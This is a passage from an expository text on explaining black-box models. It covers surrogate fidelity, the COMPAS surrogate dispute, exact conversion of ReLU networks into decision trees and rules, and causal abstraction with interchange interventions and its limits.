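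Suppose another lender's black box refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income and who has missed at least one payment. It refuses a woman who earns 40,000 a year, owes 30,000 and has missed two payments. One explainer generates applicants with her income who owe between 10,000 and 50,000 and have missed one to three payments. In this neighbourhood, the rule "refuse anyone who owes more than 20,000" always matches the black box. Another explainer generates applicants with her income who owe between 25,000 and 35,000 and have missed from zero to four payments. In that neighbourhood, the rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment" always matches.

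The woman is at the centre of both neighbourhoods, and both rules predict that she will be refused. One rule implies that she should reduce her debt, while the other implies that her debt makes no difference. Each rule has a fidelity of 100% on the applicants its maker invented.

Widely used methods differ in just this way. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared how several of them choose their inputs:

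| Method | Inputs it uses |
|---|---|
| LIME | Random variations centred on the case, with more weight on closer ones |
| GSLS | An even spread around the nearest input that gets the opposite answer |
| LORE | Similar inputs with the same answer and with the opposite answer, found by a search that imitates evolution |
| KernelSHAP | Combinations in which some features keep the case's values and the others vary |

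By default, LIME uses the number of features, not the case being explained, to set how fast the weight falls with distance, so its neighbourhood may miss the part of the boundary that matters. GSLS targets the boundary directly, but someone still has to decide how large an area to cover. KernelSHAP is designed instead to divide a prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, which in effect compares the applicant with the whole population rather than with people like her.

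Poyiadzi and colleagues plotted the neighbourhoods these methods generated for one input to one network and found that they looked very different from one another. They also ran LIME and SHAP on a single prediction from a model trained on census data, and got conflicting explanations. They complain that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. A customer refused a loan may want to know how she differs from similar people the lender accepted, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination, so they need different information from the model.

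Checking only the case itself avoids the need to choose a neighbourhood. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) give a local surrogate a fidelity of 1 if it agrees with the black box on that case and 0 if it does not. This measure is easy to compute but very undemanding, since the rule "refuse everybody" scores 1 as an explanation of any refusal.

### Agreement for different reasons

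Two models can also agree about nearly everyone while using different features, if those features are strongly correlated. Suppose the lender's network looks only at income and approves anyone who earns at least 30,000. The applications also include a flag for postcodes in poorer districts, and for 98% of applicants the flag is on if they earn less than 30,000 and off otherwise. A surrogate that refuses applicants with the flag and approves the rest has a fidelity of 98%. If half of the applicants earn at least 30,000 and half have the flag, its kappa is 0.96.

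If we reverse the flag on all 1,000 applications in a sample and leave the incomes unchanged, the network's answers stay the same but all of the surrogate's answers change, so agreement drops from 98% to 2%. An applicant who trusted the surrogate might move to another district when she needed a higher income, and a regulator who trusted it might accuse the lender of discriminating by district.

A larger sample from the same population would not change the 98%. Only the 2% of applicants whose postcode and income don't go together reveal the difference, and if the two always went together, no real applicant would reveal it. An explainer who can send invented applications to the network can quickly find the difference by changing one feature at a time, but someone who has only the records of past decisions may never find it.

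In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici study all models of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit, rather than relying on a single surrogate. They measure how much a model relies on a feature by exchanging that feature's values between people, then dividing the model's error after the exchange by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the exchange made no difference to the error. They then look for the lowest and highest ratios among these models.

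Shuffling the postcode flags at random would raise the postcode surrogate's disagreement with the network from 2% to about 50%, a ratio of 25. Another surrogate might use income instead, with a slightly misplaced cut-off, and also disagree with the network about 2% of applicants. Shuffling the postcode flags would not change its disagreement, so its ratio would be 1. Surrogates with 98% fidelity can therefore ignore postcode or depend on it completely, and the fidelity score does not show which of them resembles the network.

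Such mistakes can be accidental, but Aïvodji and colleagues warn that people can also deliberately build a surrogate that agrees with an unfair model while hiding the real reason for its decisions.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the secret risk score for offenders, was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence came from a model it had fitted to COMPAS's scores.

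*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and fitted a logistic regression to them. The regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, predicted whether each of 6,172 defendants had received a low score or a higher one. The inputs were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Because the regression was fitted to COMPAS's outputs, it was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS.

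ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when the other factors were equal. That figure comes from the regression's weights. The regression gives an 18% chance of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence, and a 26% chance for a Black man with the same record.

Rudin had already used this regression in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* as an example of how a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) supported the charge with a partial reconstruction of COMPAS. According to the documentation, a person's age and age at first arrest were the only inputs that could lower the score. The lowest score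 at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier record and show the effect of age alone. Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted the scores against age and found that the lower edge was a curve, although the documented formula implied a straight line.

This matters for race because ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, a 26-year-old man scores about 0.64 points higher than a 40-year-old man on COMPAS's raw scale for general reoffending because of age alone, but ProPublica's regression puts both men in the same age group. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so the regression may have attributed to race some differences that were due to age.

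Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and used four kinds of model to try to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. Adding race lowered the average error for the general score from 0.573 to 0.562 in the linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 in the most accurate one. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. But race reduced the error slightly in every comparison, by about 2% to 3% for the general score, so their statement that it "does not improve prediction accuracy" is a little too strong.

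Their reconstruction also has large gaps, which they acknowledge. They had no questionnaire data on work, education or drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after they removed the age effect. Only the company could confirm their assumptions.

The company, Northpointe, also objected to ProPublica's regression, calling it misspecified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as a way to look for a relationship between race and high scores after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. The journalists add that this relationship remained when they also controlled for whether people went on to reoffend. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US federal courts' website, concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased.

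Northpointe also disputed the work of Rudin and colleagues, who quote its reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe called the published formula an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that their conjecture about age was right. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they redid part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history.

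Much of the disagreement is about what the regression was meant to show. It is weak evidence that COMPAS uses race in its calculation, for the same reason that the postcode surrogate is weak evidence about the lender's network. Race may be a proxy for finer differences in age, or for answers about jobs and education that ProPublica did not have. The regression is stronger evidence that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar records, although the broad age groups may have exaggerated the gap. A score can produce such a gap without using race, for example if it is based on questions such as how hard it is to find a well-paid job, which the COMPAS questionnaire includes.

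ProPublica's best-known finding compares COMPAS scores with whether defendants later reoffended, so an error in the surrogate regression cannot undermine it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues answer this finding differently from the regression, by showing that a model based only on age would be just as unfair by this standard.

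*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows how easily one feature can replace another in these data. It examines many good models of reoffending among 7,214 Broward County defendants and finds some that do not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not. These models predicted reoffending instead of COMPAS scores, so they do not show how COMPAS works. Sending COMPAS pairs of invented questionnaires that differed in a single answer would have been a much better test, but neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues had the access to do it.

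### External and internal fidelity

Following Messalas and colleagues, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) distinguish two kinds of fidelity in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*. *External fidelity* is the extent to which the surrogate's predictions match the black box's. *Internal fidelity* is the extent to which the surrogate reaches its predictions in the way the black box does. The postcode surrogate has high external fidelity but low internal fidelity.

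A common way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the features by importance in each model and compare the rankings. Kendall's $\tau$ compares them pair by pair. The lender's four features form six pairs, and if the two models rank five pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. *Unifying VXAI* describes another option, which is to score importance with SHAP or a similar method and count how many of the most important features the two models share.

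*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, examining when a model with accessible internals can help explain a closed one. *Prediction fidelity* compares the models' outputs, and *attribution fidelity* compares how those outputs change when researchers remove parts of the input one at a time. Researchers can measure both without seeing inside either model, as long as they can obtain the probabilities each model assigns to its outputs. The paper treats high prediction fidelity with low attribution fidelity as a critical failure for anyone using one model to explain the other.

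Comparing importance scores can detect a surrogate that uses postcode in place of income, but only if the scores separate correlated features. Suppose an applicant earns more than 30,000 and has no postcode flag. The network uses only income and approves half of all applicants, including her, so her output of 1 is 0.5 above the average. Shapley values divide this difference between income and postcode by revealing the two features in each possible order and averaging each feature's effect.

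One version of the method fills in an unknown feature with values typical of people who share the known ones. Learning that she has no flag then raises the expected approval rate from 50% to 98%, because people without the flag usually earn enough. Income gets a credit of 0.26 and postcode gets 0.24, although the network doesn't use postcode. For the postcode surrogate the two credits are swapped, so the two models look very similar. Another version fills in unknown features with values drawn from the whole population. Income then gets all the credit in the network, and postcode gets all of it in the surrogate. Whether the models look similar therefore depends on which version is used, and a reader of the final scores might never notice which one it was.

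These measures are also "internal" only to a limited extent, because SHAP and removal tests work by changing inputs and recording outputs. Two models that agreed on every possible input, including invented ones, would get identical importance scores even if they computed their answers in different ways. The two programs for computing an absolute value would therefore get a perfect score for internal fidelity.

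Bonasera and Carrizosa propose measures that use the internal structure of the black box when it is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Their surrogate is a short list of rules taken from the forest. One measure is the percentage of trees that have at least one complete path, from the first question to an answer, among the rules. The other is the percentage that have at least one condition in the rules. Both are lenient because a tree counts in full even if the list preserves only one of its paths or conditions. They also work only because the forest and the surrogate consist of the same kind of parts. A neural network has no branches to compare with a rule list, so testing whether the two compute an answer in the same way first requires specifying which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

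## Exact conversions of networks into trees and rules

Many neural networks have branches, in a sense, because they consist largely of ReLU units ("rectified linear units"). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, usually with a constant. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. Whether the total is positive is a yes-or-no question, like those in a decision tree. A program that can read the network's weights can use these questions to build a tree that has perfect fidelity, meaning the same outputs as the network, but isn't simple.

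### From units to branches

A unit is active for an input if its total is positive. An active unit passes its total on and an inactive one contributes nothing, so once we know which units are active, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition. For a network with two hidden layers (layers of units between the inputs and the output), the output is:

$$f(x) = W_2 A_2 W_1 A_1 W_0\, x$$

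The matrices $W_0$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the network's weights, including the constants. $A_1$ and $A_2$ have a 1 on the diagonal for each active unit and zeros elsewhere. Inputs with the same pattern of active units share the same $A_1$ and $A_2$, so the five matrices multiply to give one set of weights on the original features. The network is therefore linear within each pattern, though the weights differ between patterns.

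Suppose a lender has a tiny network that considers only an applicant's debt $d$, in tens of thousands, and the number of missed payments $m$. It has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and approves anyone whose score $s$ is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ d + 2m - 4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ d - 4), \qquad s = 2 - h_1 - h_2$$

The equivalent tree first asks whether $h_1$ is active and then whether $h_2$ is. Two questions allow at most four leaves:

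| Is $d + 2m > 4$? | Is $d > 4$? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | $2$ | approve |
| no | yes | none | impossible |
| yes | no | $6 - d - 2m$ | approve if $d + 2m < 6$ |
| yes | yes | $10 - 2d - 2m$ | approve if $d + m < 5$ |

No applicant fits the second row, because $m$ cannot be negative and so $d + 2m$ is above 4 whenever $d$ is. Without that row, the tree has three leaves. For an applicant who owes 30,000 and has missed two payments, the answers are "yes" and then "no", and her score is $6 - 3 - 4 = -1$. The network gives the same result, since $h_1$ is 3 and $h_2$ is 0.

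The method also works for deeper networks. The total of a unit in the second layer depends on the outputs of the first layer, but the tree tests every first-layer unit before it reaches the second layer, so that total becomes a weighted sum of the original features. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, convert networks this way, unit by unit, and then discard any path whose conditions contradict one another. The conversion is exact only if each unit's response consists of straight pieces, as a ReLU unit's does. A curved response must be approximated with straight pieces, and more pieces mean more branches.

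### How large the tree becomes

Each extra unit can double the number of patterns, so a network with $n$ hidden units has up to $2^n$ patterns. That is 4 for two units, 4,096 for 12 and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ for 96.

Many of these patterns may be impossible, especially when there are few features. With two features and one hidden layer, each unit changes from inactive to active along a straight line, and 12 lines can cut a plane into at most 79 regions. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use linear programming to check whether a set of conditions can hold together, which avoids growing impossible branches. They prove that the size of the tree then grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. The exponent is the number of inputs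 times the number of layers, so the bound is useful for a controller with two inputs but not for a network with 54.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, remove far more branches. Their algorithm, RENTT, builds only the paths that inputs in a data set actually follow. They tested it on networks that classify irises, wines, diabetes patients, cars and plots of forest in the Rocky Mountains:

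| Data set | Records | Units in the two hidden layers | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the tree | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 8 and 4 | 77% | 77% | 114 |
| Wine Quality | 178 | 8 and 4 | 92% | 92% | 68 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 and 4 | 75% | 75% | 169 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 8 and 4 | 94% | 94% | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 581,012 | 64 and 32 | 88% | 88% | 7,638,684 |

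The network and the tree also had equal errors on four tasks that required predicting a number.

The forest tree has about 13 nodes for every record in the data. A table listing each record with the network's answer would match the network equally well on those records and have far fewer entries. Unlike the table, the tree also gives the network's output for a new plot of forest, if the plot produces a pattern of active units that has occurred before. If the pattern is new, the tree has no path for it. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this and note that adding the missing path requires keeping the original network. Their trees are therefore exact on the data but not on every possible input. Removing only the impossible patterns would make them exact everywhere, but would take much more time and memory.

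The forest network is small, with about 5,700 weights. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, show that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves whose questions combine several features. A network can be this compact because many branches share the same units, whereas a tree has to represent each branch separately. Judged by compactness alone, the black box would be the explanation of the tree.

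Some of the tree's size comes from how the network computes its function rather than from the function itself. One of Monke and colleagues' networks had learned the absolute value function, which takes two formulas ($-x$ for negative inputs and $x$ for positive ones), but its tree had 39 nodes. Another network had learned a weighted sum of three inputs, which takes one formula, but its tree had 48 nodes. The trees are larger because they represent the 12 hidden units in each network.

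A much shorter exact equivalent may therefore exist, particularly if only the decisions have to match. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, points out that very different scores can lead to the same decisions once a cut-off is applied. The lender's tiny network approves an applicant exactly when $d + 2m < 6$ and $d + m < 5$. This rule leaves out the scores and the hidden units, but it gives the same decision as the three-leaf tree for every applicant. It was easy to find because the network has only two units, and the conversion algorithms do not look for such a rule.

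### Complete and shortened rule lists

The questions in these trees usually combine several features, which makes them hard to read. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids this by requiring every feature to be a category, such as a colour or an income band. In their example, a small network classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their colour and size. The algorithm works out when each unit is active and combines the results into two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and big, or if it is red and medium.

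For four real data sets, they trained networks with six and three hidden units and extracted every rule that leads to a positive answer. These full lists have 100% fidelity, because they cover every possible combination of categories. Lal and Mithal then made shorter lists by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training record:

| Data set | Rules in the full list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list | Fidelity of the short list on the network's errors |
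|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

How much fidelity is lost by shortening the list varies widely between datasets. For Adult Income, which concerns whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, dropping 96% of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. For Cars, dropping only 19 rules lowered it by more than five points. A simple decision tree trained to imitate the Cars network had a fidelity of 95.1%, slightly higher than that of the short list.

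The last column matters to anyone who wants to find out why a network makes mistakes. For Cars, the short list gave the correct answer in nearly half of the cases the network got wrong, so someone using it to look for the network's errors would have missed those. The full list reproduces every error. These percentages seem to rest on few cases, since they are consistent with totals of 13 errors for Cars and 32 for Nursery.

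A person can read any single rule in the full Adult Income list, but is unlikely to get an overall view from all 12,802. Memorising the positive training records would take only 1,793 rules, though these would not cover new combinations. Lal and Mithal attribute some of the length to their algorithm, which always considers the features in the same order and so splits general rules into several narrower ones. Even the two tomato rules could be combined into one, which would say that the tomato is ripe if it is red and not small.

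### Uses for a tree that nobody can read

An exact tree gives the exact formula behind each decision. The applicant who owes 30,000 and has missed two payments can see that her score is $6 - d - 2m$, so she would be approved if she paid off slightly more than 10,000. A missed payment counts as much as 20,000 of debt for her, but only as much as 10,000 for people who owe more than 40,000. Unlike LIME, this method doesn't require anyone to choose a neighbourhood, because the pattern of active units determines where each formula holds.

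But she does not need the tree for this, because the lender can run her application through the network, note which units are active and multiply out the weights. The tree also lists all the other regions and their formulas. A search program could use that list if the smallest change that would get her approved moves her into a different region. The program would need a complete tree, because one that RENTT had pruned might lack the path she needs. Monke and colleagues suggest such searches but leave them for future work.

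An exact formula can also apply to very few cases. The tree for the forest data has 7.6 million nodes across roughly 100 levels, and no level can have more nodes than there are patterns in the data. There must therefore be more than 70,000 patterns, so each formula covers at most eight plots of forest on average.

The best evidence that a tree can be useful even if nobody reads it comes from verification, which means proving that a system will behave as required. Chang and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first build up speed in a valley. Each network takes the car's position and velocity as input and outputs whether to accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The researchers wanted to prove that the car would reach the top within a set number of steps from every starting point in a given range.

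To verify the controller, Chang and colleagues gave a solver the car's equations of motion and a logical description of the controller. A description of the network needs extra variables for its hidden units, while the tree's conditions refer directly to position and velocity. Using the tree made verification up to 21 times faster for the car, and up to twice as fast for a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They propose verifying the tree and leaving the network in control. The proof also holds for the network because the two always choose the same action.

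These speeds come from a method that considers one or two steps at a time and overestimates where the car could be. When the solver had to consider all the steps at once, a network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds for any run longer than 38 steps. The equivalent three-leaf tree reached the same time limit at 64 steps. For the pole, neither kind of controller got beyond 10 steps.

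Monke and colleagues also use their trees to check two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. They applied both methods to each network and then to its tree, expecting the same importance scores because the two models are equivalent. On the classification tasks, the scores differed by 14% to 277%. They conclude that the methods are unreliable. That may be true, but the scores could also differ because both methods use invented inputs, on which a pruned tree may not match its network.

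### Whether the exact tree explains the network

Researchers disagree about how much converting a network into a tree helps people understand it. Aytekin (*Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, 2022) counts interpretability among the benefits of the tree form. Seidel and Borghoff (*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, 2025) describe decision trees as a transparent framework for showing how a network operates. Monke and colleagues, who have built much larger trees, call them "too complex to understand" and offer importance scores derived from them as explanations instead.

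The forest tree supports Monke and colleagues' view. Even a single path through it can be hard to read, because the path includes a test for each of the 96 hidden units, and each test can involve all 54 features. Following one path can therefore mean working through 5,184 weights, almost as many as there are in the whole network. This weakens the common argument that a large tree is still readable because each input follows only one path. The tests also have no meaning in terms of forests. Each one checks whether a particular unit is active, and nothing in the tree explains why that should matter for spruce or pine.

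The verification results give more support to the claim that a match is enough. Nobody had to understand the tree, and the proof carried over to the network only because the match was exact. But the match alone cannot explain why the tree was useful, since the solver was slower on the network itself. The tree helped because its form suited the solver. This fits Erasmus and colleagues' view that an equivalent model can help without being smaller.

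The tiny lending network allows a cleaner comparison, because the three-leaf tree and the two-condition rule both make the same decisions as the network. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether extra debt could ever turn a refusal into an approval. She can see from the rule that it can't, because a larger $d$ makes both conditions harder to meet. With the tree, she has to check the formula in each leaf, and then check that extra debt can't turn a refusal into an approval by moving her from one leaf to another. She can reach the same answer this way, but for a tree with millions of nodes she would need a program.

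## Matching the internal computation instead of the outputs

Comparing outputs can't show whether the three-leaf tree or the two-condition rule is closer to how the lender's tiny network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal parts of neural networks, use a stricter test. They change a value in the middle of the network's calculation and check whether the known model responds the same way to the same change.

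### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network and the known model as systems of variables in which some variables determine others. The known model is usually an algorithm with a few steps. An alignment map gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units in the network and a rule for translating the group's activity into a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a group's activity always has the effect that the algorithm predicts for changing the corresponding variable.

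Researchers cannot test every possible internal value, so they use values that the network produces on actual inputs. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activity of one group of units with that group's activity on another input, the source. The rest of the calculation then continues as usual. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats agreement under these interventions as a weaker condition than full abstraction, because it covers only internal states that arise from actual inputs.

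*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,b(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) = g(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ is the source, $h$ is the activity of a group of units in the network $b$, and $v$ is the matching variable in the known model $g$. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is the same as fidelity.

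Geiger and colleagues accept that a network's weights already give a causal account of everything it does. They want an algorithm because the weights don't give people any understanding. But their definition doesn't require the algorithm to be easier to understand. An alignment map can simplify the network by dropping variables, merging several into one, or merging several values of one variable, but it doesn't have to do any of these. A network aligned with itself passes every test, so an exact copy counts as a match.

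### Identical outputs and a failed test

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a steady job and a clean payment record, and also anyone who has a guarantor. An analyst proposes a two-step algorithm. It first sets a variable called "creditworthy" to "yes" if the applicant has a steady job and a clean record, then approves the applicant if she is creditworthy or has a guarantor.

Network A works in the same way. One hidden unit is on for applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, another is on for applicants with a guarantor, and the network approves if either unit is on. In network B, one hidden unit is on for applicants with a steady job or a guarantor, the other is on for applicants with a clean record or a guarantor, and the network approves only if both are on. With $J$, $R$ and $G$ for the job, the record and the guarantor, the two networks compute the same function:

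$$(J \wedge R) \vee G \;=\; (J \vee G) \wedge (R \vee G)$$

Both networks therefore agree with the algorithm on all eight kinds of applicant, and comparing their SHAP scores would not tell them apart.

An interchange intervention can reveal a mismatch between the algorithm and network B. Suppose the analyst aligns "creditworthy" with both of network B's hidden units. The base applicant has no job, a poor record and no guarantor, and the source applicant has only a guarantor. The analyst replaces the base applicant's values for "creditworthy" and the two hidden units with the source applicant's. The algorithm still refuses the base applicant, because the source applicant is not creditworthy either. But network B now approves the base applicant, because both units are on for the source applicant.

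Aligning "creditworthy" with only the first unit fails too. If the source has a steady job, a clean record and no guarantor, the swap makes the algorithm approve the base applicant. In network B it turns on the first unit but leaves the second off, so the network refuses her. With eight possible bases and eight possible sources, there are 64 swaps to try:

| Network | Units aligned with "creditworthy" | Matching outputs | IIA |
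|---|---|---|---|
| A | the job-and-record unit | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| B | the job-or-guarantor unit | 44 of 64 | 69% |
| B | the record-or-guarantor unit | 44 of 64 | 69% |
| B | both units | 40 of 64 | 63% |

A network that approved everybody would match on 40 swaps, so 44 is a poor score.

No other way of reading network B's hidden units would bring it to 100%. Both units are on for someone who has only a guarantor and for someone who has a steady job and a clean record but no guarantor, even though only one of these people is creditworthy.

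### Unrestricted alignment maps

Trained networks rarely have a separate unit for each variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which four units carry the result for one pair and four others carry the result for the other, and it passes every interchange test. When they train a network on the task instead, they can't tell from its weights whether it uses this algorithm, because each result may be spread over many units.

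Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's intermediate results in a layer of the network, even if they are spread across several units. It learns a rotation of the layer's activity, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the original units. Researchers swap values along the new coordinates, then rotate back. The method adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

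A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test on any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
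- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Network B violates the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that, if rounding is ignored, transformers (the networks behind most language models) almost certainly satisfy this assumption before training. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory but think it holds in practice.

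Roughly, the theorem is true because the alignment map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each layer's activity identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can recover the input and calculate the value the algorithm would give any variable. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern of activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and their proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

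Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps on the hierarchical equality task, using a network with three layers of 16 units each. With linear maps, IIA for the two-comparison algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network makes its comparisons earlier. But with non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. It even exceeded 80% on untrained networks with random weights. For an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, IIA stayed near chance level (50%) with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough for this algorithm.

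They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to answer correctly at about step 3,000 of training, whereas the most flexible map gave near-perfect IIA from the start.

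These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The maps also worked on test sentences outside their training data. But when the test sentences used entirely new names, IIA was low, so the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the model.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers can find whatever algorithm they like if they allow any map between the network and the algorithm, but with only linear maps, they may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do.

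### Whether simplicity has moved from the known model to the map

The alignment map is like a translator's dictionary. A translator who may use a different dictionary for every sentence can turn any book into any other, and the theorem shows that a match similarly means little unless the map is restricted. In that sense, the map, rather than the known model, has to be simple. The algorithm can be any length, provided that the map does not itself perform the algorithm's computation.

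Linear alignment maps are useful because they can do very little calculation of their own, so a high IIA is more likely to reflect the network. People usually want a surrogate to be simple so that they can understand it, but nobody has to understand the alignment map. A linear map for a layer of 16 units is a table of 256 numbers, which would mean nothing to most readers.

Researchers can also use safeguards other than simplicity, such as testing a map on new names or comparing its score with the score on a random network. A complicated map that passed both tests would be better evidence than an untested linear map. Linear maps don't remove the problem. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, they sometimes achieved an IIA higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

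The map counts toward the size of the explanation, because an engineer needs both the map and the algorithm to predict the effect of changing a unit. A three-line algorithm is therefore not a compact explanation if its map is a large neural network.

### Several algorithms in one network

Even with strict limits on the map, a network can match more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could check a very large number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true, checks whether only the second is true, and accepts either case.

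They looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched the network for *circuits*, meaning parts that reproduce its outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignment maps with an IIA of 100%. Each algorithm had at least one such map, so the network passed the interchange test for two different accounts of how it worked.

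As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map.

These tasks make it unusually hard to tell explanations apart. Two true-or-false inputs give only four cases, apart from some random noise, so there are few distinct swaps to try. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

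Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation that fits did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the brain seemed to respond because the researchers had not corrected for the many comparisons they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks make similar mistakes, since they produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

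The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a network. Its quality depends on three choices: which questions to ask, which surrogates to allow, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of a surrogate $e$ is:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(b),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $b$, drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$, and $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer. $D$ measures how far that answer is from the true one. Burkart and Huber's formula for training a surrogate has the same form, but its questions are all of the form "what is the output for this input?" If the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, IIA equals $1 - L_\mu(e)$.

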